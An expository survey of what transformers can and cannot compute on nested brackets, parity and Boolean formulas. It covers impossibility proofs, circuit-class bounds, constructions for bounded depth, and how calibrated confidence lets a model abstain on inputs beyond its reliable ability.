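# The limits of transformers on nested structure, and whether language models can know them

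## Nested brackets, counting and what a transformer does in one pass

The transformer is the neural-network design behind nearly all current large language models. It takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words, pieces of words or single symbols) and passes them through a fixed number of layers, processing all positions in parallel. Since 2019 theorists have studied which patterns such a computation can recognise. Much of their work concerns nested structure, such as brackets inside brackets, clauses inside clauses, and blocks of code inside blocks of code. They work with formal languages, which are sets of strings, such as the set of all correctly bracketed strings.

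The theory bears on ordinary requests, such as when a programmer asks a language model to repair a long source file whose brackets do not match. The model may repair the file, report that it cannot do so reliably, or produce an invented fix, which is a correction it proposes or claims to have made without a working check. An invented fix can be right by luck, but the programmer has to run a parser, a program that reads the structure of code, to find out.

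In *#_ as a semantic block-closing marker for LLM-friendly Clojure*, a thread on the ClojureVerse forum, one programmer reports that models often miscount closing parentheses in Clojure, a programming language that uses many of them. Another replies that Claude Opus 4.6 almost never struggles with them and can fix its own mistakes. An instruction page on skills.sh, *clojure-paren-repair* (2026), forbids coding agents to fix brackets by hand and directs them to a repair program. This evidence is anecdotal, but *Failure by Interference* (Rai, Moran and colleagues, 2025) documented the same errors in models with 124 million to 7 billion parameters, which are small by current standards.

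### Depth, counting and the stack

A Dyck language is the set of correctly nested strings over a given stock of brackets. Dyck-1 has one type of bracket, Dyck-2 has two, and Dyck-k has k. The nesting depth at a point in a string is the number of brackets open there. Yao, Peng and colleagues (2021), in *Self-Attention Networks Can Process Bounded Hierarchical Languages*, write it as the number of opening brackets so far minus the number of closing ones. The depth of a whole string is the highest value it reaches. The Dyck-2 string `([()[]])` has depth 3:

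| Symbol | `(` | `[` | `(` | `)` | `[` | `]` | `]` | `)` |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depth after it | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Brackets still open | `(` | `( [` | `( [ (` | `( [` | `( [ [` | `( [` | `(` | none |

With one type of bracket, a checker only needs to track the running depth. A string belongs to Dyck-1 exactly when its depth never falls below zero and ends at zero.

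Counting fails with two types of bracket, even with a separate count for each. In `([)]` the number of open round brackets runs 1, 1, 0, 0 and the number of open square brackets runs 0, 1, 1, 0. Neither count goes negative and both end at zero, but the string is wrong because the square bracket opens inside the round pair and closes outside it. The strings that meet these two conditions for every bracket type form a larger language than the correctly nested strings do. Strobl, Merrill and colleagues call it Shuffle-Dyck in *What Formal Languages Can Transformers Express?* (2023).

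A checker needs a stack to reject `([)]`. A stack is a memory that gives access only to the item most recently added. The checker puts each opening bracket on top of the stack. When a closing bracket arrives, it removes the top item and compares the two types. After the first two symbols of `([)]`, the stack holds a round bracket with a square one on top. The next symbol is a closing round bracket, which doesn't match the square one, so the check fails. A stack needs more memory than a counter. At depth 20, a counter holds one number, while a stack over two bracket types may hold any of 2^20, or 1,048,576, different sequences, each of which requires a different series of closing brackets.

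Bounded Dyck languages contain only the correctly nested strings whose depth never exceeds a fixed number D. With two types of bracket and D = 3, there are 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 = 15 possible stacks of unclosed brackets, so a machine with a fixed amount of memory can check strings of any length.

Repairing brackets takes more information than checking them. Swapping two neighbouring symbols in `([)]` gives `[()]`, `()[]` or `([])`, depending on which pair is swapped. A parser accepts all three, so identifying the one the programmer wanted requires knowing what the code is for.

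### Why brackets stand for nesting in general

Theorists study bare brackets because of a theorem by the linguist Noam Chomsky and the mathematician Marcel-Paul Schützenberger. It concerns context-free languages, those that a grammar can generate by replacing one symbol at a time without regard to its neighbours. The nesting in most programming languages is of this kind. By the theorem, a language L is context-free exactly when some number k, some regular language R and some homomorphism h satisfy

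L = h(Dyck-k ∩ R).

A regular language is one that a machine with finite memory can recognise, and a homomorphism replaces each symbol with a fixed string, which may be empty. Together they can turn Dyck-1 into the language of some number of a's followed by the same number of b's. Intersecting Dyck-1 with a regular language keeps only the strings in which every opening bracket comes before every closing one. A homomorphism then replaces `(` with a and `)` with b, so `((()))` becomes aaabbb.

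Relabelling and finite-memory filtering add no unbounded nesting, so any unbounded nesting in a context-free language comes from the brackets. This doesn't mean that every context-free language is as hard as Dyck-2. In *Theoretical Limitations of Self-Attention in Neural Sequence Models*, which gave the first impossibility proofs in this field, Hahn (2019) points out that even a restricted transformer can recognise the example language of a's and b's by looking for a symbol in the wrong half of the string.

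Code nests function calls, loops and data structures, and the brackets in a formula such as ((2 + 3) × (4 − 1)) set the order of operations. English also nests clauses. In "the keys that the guard whom the warden hired dropped were rusty", the verbs "hired", "dropped" and "were" go with "warden", "guard" and "keys", the reverse of the order in which the nouns appear. People find such sentences hard, and Yao and colleagues cite linguistic studies in which this kind of embedding rarely goes deeper than three levels.

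Chatbots also produce nested structure when they format their replies. Many write in Markdown, a plain-text markup that sets off code in fenced blocks, and one fenced block may contain another. In *LatentMD*, Lee and Kang (2026) gave nine models prompts that varied the wrapping and nesting of these blocks. In the main part of the test, a third of the prompts required an outer fence around the whole reply, the condition most likely to cause errors, and 38.0% of the complete responses had the right content but broken boundaries. Nesting alone was not the main cause. A fence, unlike a bracket, can open and close with the same mark, so an inner fence may end the outer block early. When Lee and Kang had the models use a different mark for the outer fence, the share of responses with correct boundaries rose from 7.2% to 37.0%.

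### Parity and majority

Two tasks on strings of bits test counting separately from nesting. The goal in parity is to determine whether the number of ones is even or odd, and in majority, whether more than half of the bits are ones. The string 10110 has three ones out of five bits, so its parity is odd and its majority answer is yes.

Changing any one bit of a string changes its parity, however long the string is, but changes its majority only when the number of ones is already close to half. Parity also matters in nested expressions, because an even number of nested negations leaves a statement's truth value unchanged and an odd number reverses it. Hahn chose to study parity, alongside Dyck-2, because it is part of evaluating logical formulas.

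### One pass through the layers

A single pass is one run of the input through the layers, with no intermediate text. It begins with embedding, in which the model looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each token and adds a second vector that encodes the token's position.

Each layer then moves information between positions with an attention step. The layer computes a query, a key and a value vector from the vector at each position. It scores the fit between the query at position i and the key at position j by their scaled dot product, q_i · k_j / √d, where d is the number of entries in the key vector. It converts the scores for position i into weights that add up to one, takes the weighted average of the values, and adds the result to the vector at position i. In a language model, each position can draw only on itself and earlier positions. A small feed-forward network then transforms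 the vector at each position separately.

After the last layer, the vector at the final position supplies the answer, either a yes-or-no decision or a set of probabilities for the next token. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) sets out this computation in full and treats the number of layers as a constant. This matters for nesting because a checker with a stack takes one step per symbol, while a transformer given a longer input processes more positions in parallel but takes no more successive steps.

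Softmax attention, which real models use, makes each weight proportional to e raised to the power of the score, so scores of 2, 1 and 0 give weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Hard attention is an idealisation in which the highest score gets all the weight, so each position reads from exactly one other. This makes it easier to analyse, but it can't count by averaging over many positions. Softmax attention takes a plain average when all scores are equal, and *The Transformer Cookbook* (Yang, Watson and colleagues, 2025) includes this among its basic constructions. If each opening bracket has the value +1 and each closing bracket −1, the average after the five symbols `([()[` is 3/5, which is the depth divided by the number of symbols read.

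Such averages depend on precision, the number of bits the model may use for each internal number. Suppose it keeps eight bits after the binary point, so its smallest positive value is 1/256. An average over 1,000 positions needs weights of 1/1,000, which round to zero. Strobl and colleagues explain that, for this reason, theorists often let the precision grow with the logarithm of the input length. This growth is slow, since 20 bits are enough to give a million positions different numbers.

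### Circuit classes

A Boolean circuit is a network of logic gates that turns input bits into one output bit. A transformer's fixed stack of layers resembles a circuit of fixed depth, so theorists place transformers among known classes of circuits. Each class allows a different circuit for every input length n, as long as the number of gates grows no faster than a polynomial in n.

| Class | Gates | Depth | Example problem |
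|---|---|---|---|
| AC0 | AND, OR and NOT, with any number of inputs to an AND or OR | constant | bounded Dyck |
| TC0 | the same, plus majority gates | constant | parity |
| NC1 | AND, OR and NOT, with at most two inputs each | grows as log n | finding the truth value of a Boolean formula |

Parity, majority and Dyck-k without a depth bound all lie outside AC0. Circuits with majority gates can compute parity in a few layers. With some constant inputs added, a majority gate can test whether at least j bits are ones. The circuit runs this test for every j at once and outputs "even" if, for some even j, the test passes for j but fails for j + 1.

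AC0 lies inside TC0, and TC0 inside NC1. Complexity theorists widely believe that evaluating Boolean formulas is beyond TC0, but no one has proved it. In August 2026 Kolaitis and Sengupta still listed as open whether TC0 contains every problem solvable in polynomial time. According to the results they collect, a single transformer pass stays within AC0 with hard attention or with softmax attention at fixed precision, and within TC0 with softmax attention at logarithmic precision. These are upper bounds, so a given kind of transformer may be able to compute much less than its class allows.

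### Three meanings of "limit"

The claim that a transformer cannot match brackets may refer to expressivity, learnability or reliability, and each calls for different evidence.

A task is within a model's expressivity if some setting of the model's weights solves it. A limit on expressivity means that no single setting works for inputs of every length. Hahn states explicitly that his theorems have this form. For any maximum length, there is a transformer that handles all shorter inputs perfectly, but the number of layers and heads (parallel attention units), or the size of the weights, must grow with that maximum. Such a theorem cannot show by itself that a particular model will fail on a particular file.

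Learnability is a limit when weights that solve a task exist but training does not find them, as sometimes happens. Parity is the standard case. Strobl and colleagues describe a softmax transformer, built by David Chiang and Peter Cholak, that recognises parity. They also describe experiments in which transformers failed to learn parity on strings of 2 to 50 bits. A related test is length generalization, which measures whether a model stays correct on inputs longer than any in its training data.

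Reliability concerns how a particular trained model's error rate changes as inputs grow, whatever the cause. In *Scaling of Capability and Efficiency at Inference Time in Large Reasoning Models*, Laber, Shafi and colleagues (2026) found that the success of five reasoning models on tasks including brackets and parity fell roughly exponentially with input size. Those models wrote a chain of thought, intermediate text that a model generates and takes as input before answering, so theorems about a single pass do not explain the decline on their own. The programmer with the broken file encounters the reliability limit first, and may never learn which of the other two limits, if either, caused it.

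### Judging a string and continuing it

Experiments and theorems also differ in the task the model performs. In recognition, the model receives a finished string and classifies it as correct or incorrect. In next-symbol prediction, it receives the beginning of a string and assigns a probability to each possible continuation. After `([`, the permitted symbols are the two opening brackets and `]`. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2023) note in *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods* that at most one closing bracket is valid at any position, so the model must in effect identify the type of the innermost open bracket.

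Papers use different standards for doing this well. Yao and colleagues say a model generates a language if, for some fixed threshold above zero, the language consists of exactly the strings in which the model gives every symbol at least that probability. Suppose that after `([` a model gives 0.3 to each permitted symbol, 0.08 to `)` and 0.02 to ending the string. With a threshold of 0.2 it passes at this point, although sampling from these probabilities would produce an error one time in ten. Hahn's results for softmax attention use a stricter standard, which requires the model's probabilities to approach the true ones as strings get longer. This difference explains part of the apparent conflict between positive and negative results. Scoring also varies. According to Strobl and colleagues, one group of experimenters required correct predictions of the possible next symbols at every point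 in a string, while Yao and colleagues averaged over the closing brackets.

### Confidence, abstention and coverage

A model can report a limit only if something in its output varies with its chance of being right. Suppose a model checks 50 short files and 50 long ones for bracket errors. It judges 48 of the short files and 22 of the long ones correctly, or 70 in all. The table compares three ways it might state its confidence and shows the result of each if it answers only when that confidence is at least 60%.

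| Confidence reports | Short files | Long files | Files answered | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 70% | 70% | 100 | 30 |
| Accurate | 96% | 44% | 50 | 2 |
| Inflated | 99% | 90% | 100 | 30 |

Calibration is the agreement between stated confidence and how often the model is right. The uniform reports are calibrated, since their confidence is always 70% and the model is right 70% of the time, but they can't be used to tell which files the model is more likely to get wrong. Discrimination is how well confidence separates the tasks a model will get right from those it will get wrong. A common measure, the AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. The AUROC is 0.5 for the uniform reports, no better than chance, and about 0.81 for both the accurate and the inflated ones.

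Abstention means declining to answer, or reporting that the task is beyond the model's reliable ability. Coverage is the share of inputs that a model answers when it may abstain. At the 60% cut-off, coverage is 50% with the accurate reports and 100% with the inflated and uniform reports. A user who knows that the inflated reports are too high can raise the cut-off to 95% and get the same 50 answers, 2 of them wrong, as with the accurate reports. No cut-off helps with the uniform reports, because they give every file the same confidence, so the model answers either all the files or none. Abstaining on the long files avoids 28 wrong answers but also withholds 22 right ones.

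## The case that one pass cannot track nesting without bound

Some of a model's errors on long nested inputs may be impossible to remove by training. The argument starts from the fixed number of layers, which gives a single pass no extra steps for a longer input. Hahn proved that, because of this limit, a transformer with hard attention must give wrong answers on some long strings. For softmax attention, he proved only that the model's confidence falls as the input grows.

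### Hard attention: capturing the heads

Under hard attention, a head reads only the highest-scoring position. An adversary who knows the model's weights and can fix a few input symbols can choose symbols that draw the highest scores. The heads then read those positions whatever the other symbols are.

Hahn proved that for any hard-attention transformer and any fraction C below 1, the adversary can leave at least Cn of the n symbols free and still make the output depend on at most c of them, where c does not grow with n. With C = 0.9, for example, fixing a tenth of a long enough string makes the output independent of all but c of the remaining symbols.

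The proof removes one layer at a time, in three steps:

1. The adversary fixes the few symbols that feed into unusually many positions, so that each remaining free symbol affects only a bounded number of them.
2. For each head, the adversary ranks the positions by the highest score each could reach. Where many heads compete for the same position, the adversary fixes the symbols there so that it reaches its top score for as many of those heads as possible.
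3. The adversary fixes a further random selection of symbols. A probability argument shows that some selection settles all the remaining heads and still leaves enough symbols free.

Each output of the first layer now depends on a bounded number of free symbols. The proof can therefore treat that layer as part of the input and repeat the same steps on the next one. Once no attention layers remain, the output depends on at most c free symbols.

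The theorem immediately implies that the model cannot compute parity. Flipping a bit that doesn't affect the output still changes the correct answer, so the model is wrong on one of the two strings. Hahn also shows that the model cannot recognize even Dyck-1, and therefore cannot recognize Dyck-2. He makes the first fifth of the string opening brackets and the last fifth closing brackets, then applies the theorem to the whole string. The free symbols in the middle can still make the string balanced or unbalanced, but the output depends on only c of them.

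The proof makes no assumptions about precision or the size of the weights. It fails for languages in which a single symbol can determine whether a string belongs. For example, a hard-attention model can check that a string consists only of ones, because one head can attend to a zero if there is one.

The constant c becomes very large, however. Each time the proof removes a layer, it replaces c with c(2^c · kH + 1), where H is the number of heads and k is a number the proof must choose large enough. Even with one head and k as low as 10, c would be 21 after one layer and about 440 million after two. The theorem rules out a model that is correct at every length, but it guarantees errors only on strings far longer than any source file.

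### Softmax attention: one symbol among n

Softmax attention gives every visible position some weight, so a few fixed symbols cannot capture a head completely. Hahn's argument here is about dilution. If every score lies between −A and A, then in a string of n symbols no position can receive more weight than

e^A / (e^A + (n − 1)e^(−A)).

For A = 2, this comes to about 0.05 at 1,000 symbols and 0.0005 at 100,000.

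Changing any one symbol except the last therefore changes the final output by an amount of order 1/n. In the first layer, the change reaches other positions only through a weight of that size. Each later layer can magnify it by at most a constant factor, and the number of layers is fixed.

Two strings that differ in one bit have opposite parity, so the model has to give opposite answers based on a vanishingly small difference. Hahn measures the model's error by cross-entropy, an average penalty that depends on the probability the model gives to the right answer. On a yes-or-no question, the penalty is zero for a model that is certain and right, and 1 bit for a model that always gives each answer 50%. In his set-up, a random process emits bits and may end the string only after an even number of ones, and the model predicts each next symbol. As the strings grow, the model's cross-entropy rises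 to that of a model that ignores the string.

The result for Dyck-2 is milder. After `([]`, the only valid closing bracket is `)`. Changing the first symbol gives `[[]`, after which only `]` is valid. In a long prefix of this kind, changing one symbol barely affects the model's output, so the model does no better than chance at choosing between the two closing brackets. Such prefixes occur in a constant share of random strings, so the gap between the model and the best possible predictor never closes.

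Neither result shows that the model gives a wrong answer, because a model that gives the right answer a probability of 0.5001 every time is always right. The dilution also depends heavily on A. With A = 10, the formula above allows one symbol to keep 99.8% of the weight in a string of a million symbols. Hahn cites studies in which the heads of trained models often concentrate on one or a few positions.

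### A parity transformer that is right but barely confident

Chiang and Cholak (2022), in *Overcoming a Theoretical Limitation of Self-Attention*, built a softmax transformer with two layers that computes parity correctly at every length. It places a marker token at position 0, before the string. For the string 10110, there are then n = 6 tokens, of which k = 3 are ones. The model works as follows:

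1. The first attention layer averages over all positions, which gives the share of ones, k/n = 3/6.
2. The feed-forward network at each position i compares this share with i/n, which the position vector supplies. It outputs 1/n at position k and zero everywhere else, so position 3 lights up, whatever symbol is there.
3. The second attention layer has two heads, one favouring odd positions and the other even positions. The difference between their averages is positive if the lit position is odd and negative if it is even.

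When n is even, the size of the difference is 2 tanh(c)/n², where the constant c sets how strongly each head favours its own positions. With c = 1, the model assigns a probability of 0.511 that 10110 has an odd number of ones. For a 99-bit string with an odd number of ones, the probability is 0.50004. Chiang and Cholak ran the model on strings of up to 1,000 bits and found no errors, but its cross-entropy climbed towards 1 bit, as Hahn's result predicts. *A completely uniform transformer for parity* (2025) gives another exact construction, with three layers.

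To restore the confidence, Chiang and Cholak used layer normalisation, a standard step that takes the vector at each position, subtracts the mean of its entries and divides by √(variance + ε), where ε is a small constant. If ε is zero, this division enlarges any difference, however tiny, to the same size. One more layer can then bring the cross-entropy as close to zero as desired at every length. Hahn's proof does not cover this case, because it assumes that a small change in a vector causes a proportionately small change in what follows.

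The repair works only if ε is exactly zero. All the implementations that Chiang and Cholak knew of add a positive ε, such as 0.00001, to keep the arithmetic stable, so Hahn's bound applies again. In their tests with a positive ε, the cross-entropy improved but still rose towards 1 bit as the strings grew. They also tried multiplying the attention scores by log n, which removes the assumption that scores stay within fixed limits. This keeps the model confident at any length on the simpler task of classifying strings by whether the first bit is a one.

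Chiang and Cholak conclude that recognising a language, being confident about it and learning it are separate matters. They regard confidence as a poor measure of expressivity, since it can depend on a detail like ε. But confidence does matter for a model that has to report its own limits. With the 60% cut-off from the earlier file-checking example, their transformer without layer normalisation would abstain on nearly every string, although it is never wrong.

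### From attention to circuits

Circuit bounds limit which answers a transformer can compute, regardless of its confidence in them. Hao, Angluin and Frank (2022) proved in *Formal Language Recognition by Hard Attention Transformers* that transformers with hard attention recognize only languages in AC0, the circuit class without majority gates. Hahn's results for hard attention follow, since parity and the Dyck languages lie outside AC0.

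The proof relies on each position holding little information. With 1,000 positions and two symbols, each position starts with one of 2,000 combinations of symbol and place, which takes about 11 bits. A head copies in the content of only one other position, so a layer with one head raises this to at most 22 bits, and a second such layer to at most 44. With n positions and a fixed number of layers, the total stays proportional to log n. A table of a layer's output for every possible content therefore has a size polynomial in n, and a constant-depth circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates can look up its entries.

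This bound does not hold for a variant of hard attention that averages over all positions tied for the highest score. Hao and colleagues also showed that this variant can recognize majority and Dyck-1, so a circuit needs majority gates to simulate it. *Saturated Transformers are Constant-Depth Threshold Circuits* (2021) placed this kind of averaging attention in TC0. *The Parallelism Tradeoff* (2022) did the same for softmax attention at logarithmic precision. The main extra work for the circuit is averaging n numbers of about log n bits each, which majority gates can do in constant depth. *Transformers in Uniform TC0* (2024) extended the bound to levels of precision far beyond practical use, so adding precision is unlikely to get transformers past it.

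*The Parallelism Tradeoff* draws the widest conclusion, that any design as parallel as the transformer would probably have similar limits. TC0 consists of problems that enough processors working in parallel can solve in constant time. Developers favour transformers because they run in parallel, which makes large-scale training affordable. On this view, the limits come from that parallelism, so replacing attention with another parallel mechanism would not remove them.

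Models that give up some parallelism fit this account. A recurrent network updates a memory as it reads each symbol, so it can compute parity at any length by flipping one stored bit. In *A Transformer with Stack Attention*, Li, White and colleagues (2024) gave each transformer layer a mechanism that imitates a stack. The model did much better than a standard transformer on two of four context-free tasks but still struggled on the other two, which involve modular arithmetic. The stack had to run step by step, which made the model substantially slower.

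### Nested tasks that may lie outside TC0

TC0 contains Dyck-2. A circuit with majority gates can count the brackets up to every position at once, which gives the nesting depth at each position. The partner of a closing bracket is the last opening bracket before it whose depth is one more than the depth after the closing bracket. In `([()[]])`, the depth after the seventh symbol, a closing square bracket, is 1, so its partner is the last earlier opening bracket at depth 2, the square bracket in second place. The circuit can test all pairs of positions at the same time and compare their bracket types, so the circuit's depth stays constant.

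Evaluating a Boolean formula seems to be harder than checking that its brackets match. Finding the value of a formula such as ((1 ∧ 0) ∨ ¬(0 ∨ 0)) also requires the value of each inner part. This problem is among the hardest in NC1, in the sense that very simple circuits can translate any other NC1 problem into it. TC0 circuits could therefore evaluate every formula only if TC0 and NC1 were the same class. If the two classes differ, no transformer with logarithmic precision can evaluate formulas of every length in a single pass.

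The same then holds for some context-free languages, because the set of true formulas is one. A true formula is 1, or ¬ followed by a false formula, or (A ∧ B) with both parts true, or (A ∨ B) with at least one part true. Similar rules define the false formulas, and together these rules form a context-free grammar. This is compatible with Chomsky and Schützenberger's theorem that every context-free language can be derived from strings of matched brackets, because a checker that uses the theorem has to find a bracket string that maps to its input, and that search may be harder than checking the brackets.

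All of this rests on the widely believed but unproved conjecture that TC0 and NC1 differ. Hahn points out that proving that softmax transformers cannot evaluate Boolean formulas perfectly would also prove that the two classes differ. His method of fixing a few inputs is little help here. Kolaitis and Sengupta note that this kind of argument fails for functions, such as majority, that depend only on how many inputs are ones. The claim that real attention cannot evaluate nested formulas is therefore well supported, but it depends on a conjecture, whereas the claim that hard attention cannot compute parity has been proved.

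### Narrower models: counting and fixed precision

A task's membership in TC0 shows only that circuits can do it, and some realistic formal models of transformers cannot express much of TC0. One such model is C-RASP, a small programming language whose main operation counts the earlier positions that meet a condition. Its programs compile into transformers. A C-RASP program for Dyck-1 counts the opening and closing brackets up to each position, then counts the positions where closing brackets outnumber opening ones. It accepts if there are no such positions and the final totals are equal.

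With two bracket types and a depth limit D, a C-RASP program can keep separate counts for each type at each of the D levels. Without a limit, the number of levels can exceed the number of counts, which is fixed for each program. A program can count the earlier positions at a fixed depth, such as 5, but not those at the same depth as the current position, which it would need to do to find a bracket's partner. This is the informal reason that Dyck-2, which is in TC0, is not in C-RASP. Parity is not in C-RASP either, because a fixed number of comparisons between counts cannot pick out the even numbers.

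Fixed precision restricts transformers further. In *Characterizing the Expressivity of Transformer Language Models*, Li and Cotterell (2025) studied softmax transformers with a fixed number of bits, no position vectors and only global heads, which can attend to all earlier positions. They proved that these models recognise exactly the languages definable in a small temporal logic, a system for describing sequences. Its only temporal operator means that a condition held at some earlier position.

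Because rounding turns very small weights into zero, attention can spread over only a limited number of positions, and the model can count only up to some threshold. It recognizes the same languages as machines with finite memory that never return to a state they have left. These machines cannot recognize even brackets of a single type nested to depth 1, because reading `()()()` requires switching back and forth between "none open" and "one open".

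Li and Cotterell (2026), in *Characterizing the Expressivity of Local Attention in Transformers*, added local heads, which attend only to a short window of preceding tokens. These supply a second operator, which tests whether a condition held one position earlier. The model can then recognize nesting of depth 1, because it only has to check that brackets alternate and that the string starts with an opening bracket and ends with a closing one. It still cannot recognize depth 2, because a long run of `()()()` may stand alone or inside an outer pair of brackets. The local heads see the same symbols in both cases, and the global heads cannot track whether the outer bracket is open when it has already opened and closed many times.

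Both papers tested these predictions by training small models on strings of up to 40 symbols and testing them on strings of 41 to 500. In the 2025 experiments, the global-only transformer's best runs reached 100% accuracy on every language inside the predicted class. Outside it, they reached 87.7% at depth 1, 83.4% at depth 2 and 52.1% on parity. A recurrent network's best runs scored 100% on all three, so the training data were sufficient. In the 2026 experiments, models with both kinds of head handled depth 1 perfectly up to 500 symbols, but no model handled depth 2 perfectly up to that length.

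The results closely match the theory, but rounding cannot explain the failures at these lengths. Li and Cotterell (2025) used 32-bit numbers, which were precise enough for attention to spread evenly over every test string. The trained models performed worse than their arithmetic allowed, which suggests that training was also a cause.

### The width of a single layer

The results so far ask whether one model can handle every length. Bhattamishra, Hahn and colleagues (2024), in *Separations in the Representational Capabilities of Transformers and Recurrent Architectures*, asked how large a model must be for strings of a given length N. For a transformer with one layer that recognises Dyck-2 strings of depth at most 2, they proved that

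m × H ≥ (N − 1) / (3(p + log N)),

where m is the width (the size of the model's vectors), H the number of heads and p the number of bits of precision. At 16 bits and 100,000 symbols, width times heads must be at least about 1,020, and the requirement grows almost in proportion to the length.

In the proof, two people, Alice and Bob, hold the symbols at the odd and even positions respectively. To compute the model's output together, each adds up their own share of the attention average and sends the result to the other, which takes at most 3m(p + log N)H bits. But the task requires them to exchange at least N − 1 bits, because in a string of adjacent pairs such as `()[]()`, Alice holds all the opening brackets and Bob all the closing ones, so they have to compare the types pair by pair. If a model with 3m(p + log N)H below N − 1 could solve the task, Alice and Bob could solve it with fewer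 bits than it requires, so no such model exists.

In experiments, one-layer transformers of width 256 were nearly perfect up to length 100 but struggled on longer inputs, while two-layer transformers of width 64 were nearly perfect up to length 400. The theorem does not explain the one-layer failure, because at length 400 and 32 bits it requires width times heads to be only about 3. The bound also does not extend to deeper models. Bhattamishra and colleagues state that no argument of this kind can work for two layers, and two layers are enough for nesting of bounded depth.

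### How the verdict depends on the model

The table below concerns expressivity at unlimited length. Strobl and colleagues report that hard attention restricted to earlier positions, with ties broken in favour of the latest one, recognises exactly the star-free languages, which include every bounded Dyck language. The table's entries for hard attention at bounded depth rely on this result.

In the two fixed-precision columns, the width is fixed and there are no position vectors. Kolaitis and Sengupta report that if the width can grow polynomially with the input, fixed precision captures all of AC0, which makes bounded nesting possible again. With the same growth in width, which is allowed in the last column, logarithmic precision captures all of TC0.

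| Task | Hard attention | Softmax, fixed precision, global heads | Softmax, fixed precision, global and local heads | C-RASP programs | Softmax, logarithmic precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One bracket type, depth 1 | possible | impossible | possible | possible | possible |
| One or more bracket types, depth up to a fixed D of 2 or more | possible | impossible | impossible | possible | possible |
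| Parity | impossible | impossible | impossible | impossible | possible |
| Dyck-1, any depth | impossible | impossible | impossible | possible | possible |
| Dyck-2, any depth | impossible | impossible | impossible | impossible | possible |
| Boolean formulas and the hardest context-free languages | impossible | impossible | impossible | impossible | impossible if TC0 and NC1 differ |

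## The case that nesting of limited depth is within reach

Hahn's proof that hard attention cannot recognise Dyck-1 uses strings whose first fifth consists of opening brackets. A string of 1,000 symbols built this way begins by nesting 200 deep, and longer strings nest deeper. Real text can be long without being deeply nested, so a model might handle all of it without ever being given the strings in the proof. Yao and colleagues made this argument in 2021. To support it, they showed how to set a transformer's weights, for any number of bracket types k and any depth limit D, so that it handles correctly nested strings of any length up to depth D.

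Limiting the depth doesn't help with parity, which involves no nesting. The earlier width bound for a single layer and the failure of softmax attention at fixed precision also apply to strings only two levels deep. The constructions for bounded depth avoid both limits by using at least two layers and numbers whose precision grows slowly with input length.

### How deep real text goes

Centre-embedded clauses, which interrupt a larger clause that resumes afterwards, behave most like brackets. Karlsson (2007), in *Constraints on multiple center-embedding of clauses*, analysed 119 examples of multiple centre-embedding from seven European languages. The deepest in writing had three embedded clauses, or four levels counting the main clause. Speech had practically no multiple centre-embedding. The earlier sentence about the warden, the guard and the keys has only two embedded clauses, but each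 describes a noun that is also its object, and Karlsson reports that this pattern does not occur.

Embedding at the edges of a sentence is limited too. According to *Constraints on multiple initial embedding of clauses* (2007), embedding at the start of a clause stops at two levels. *Multiple final embedding of clauses* (2010) reports no grammatical limit on embedding at the end of a clause, as in "the dog that chased the cat that ate the rat", but writers avoid going beyond three levels in simple styles and five in complex ones. Each level is about seven times rarer than the one before, so the fourth is about 340 times rarer than the first. Embedding at the end also puts little strain on memory, because nothing in the outer clause is left to finish afterward.

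These are patterns of usage in a few European languages, and Karlsson calls his limits "soft constraints". Yao and colleagues add that narrative and discourse can nest more deeply than single sentences.

The corpus studies don't cover code, where the argument is weaker. The one-line Clojure function `(defn area [r] (* Math/PI (* r r)))` reaches depth 3, and a program that writes data files can nest them as deeply as its data require. Still, every file has a finite depth, and a model built for a large D would cover every file up to that limit. For code, the argument depends on how many more resources a model needs as D grows.

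### Counting to depth 4

With one type of bracket, a larger D requires almost no extra resources. *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues, 2026) gives a C-RASP program for Dyck-1 up to depth 4. At each position, the program subtracts the number of closing brackets so far from the number of opening ones. It accepts a string if the difference stays between 0 and 4 at every position and ends at 0. The table shows this difference at each position for two strings of ten symbols.

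| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted string | `(` | `(` | `(` | `(` | `)` | `)` | `(` | `)` | `)` | `)` |
| Difference | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Rejected string | `(` | `(` | `(` | `(` | `(` | `)` | `)` | `)` | `)` | `)` |
| Difference | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

The second string is correctly nested, but its difference reaches 5 at the fifth position. A string such as `())(` also fails, even though it ends at 0, because its difference drops to −1 at the third position.

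The program counts twice, first to find the differences and then to check that no position so far has broken a limit. Each round of counting becomes one transformer layer, so two layers are enough. Raising the limit from 4 to 100 changes one constant and adds no layers. A model could in principle use the same count to detect when an input is too deep for it and it should abstain.

The subtraction is essential. Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues prove that C-RASP without it has the same power as softmax attention at fixed precision, which cannot handle nesting even at depth 1.

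Turning the counts into a firm yes or no is also difficult, as *The Transformer Cookbook* explains for Dyck-1 without a depth limit. Its transformer averages over positions, so a single violation in a string of n symbols may produce a value as small as 1/n² at the last position. For 1,000 symbols, that is one in a million. A feed-forward network with fixed weights cannot distinguish such small values from zero at every length. Either the designer builds a maximum length into the weights, or something outside the transformer has to inspect the final numbers.

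### Several bracket types: cancelling pairs

For more than one type, the checker also has to compare each closing bracket with its partner. Yao and colleagues' first construction uses hard attention and removes matched pairs from the inside out. The vector at each position holds the bracket's type, whether it opens or closes, its position as a fraction i/n of the length, and two bits that record whether it has a match and whether it has an error. Each of the first D layers then does the following:

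1. One head copies the position's own vector. A second fetches the nearest unmatched bracket to the left, and a third the nearest unmatched bracket to the right.
2. The feed-forward network compares each opening bracket with its unmatched neighbour on the right, and each closing bracket with its unmatched neighbour on the left.
3. If one of the two opens and the other closes, the network sets the match bit when their types agree and the error bit when they differ. If both open or both close, nothing changes.

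The left-hand head scores each candidate as j/n − m, where j is the candidate's position and m is its match bit. Unmatched brackets score above 0 and matched ones score 0 or less, so the head attends to the latest unmatched bracket. A final layer checks whether any bracket has an error or is still unmatched.

On the string `([()[]])`, which has depth 3, the layers leave the following brackets unmatched:

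| Stage | Brackets still unmatched |
|---|---|
| Input | `([()[]])` |
| After layer 1 | `([])` |
| After layer 2 | `()` |
| After layer 3 | none |

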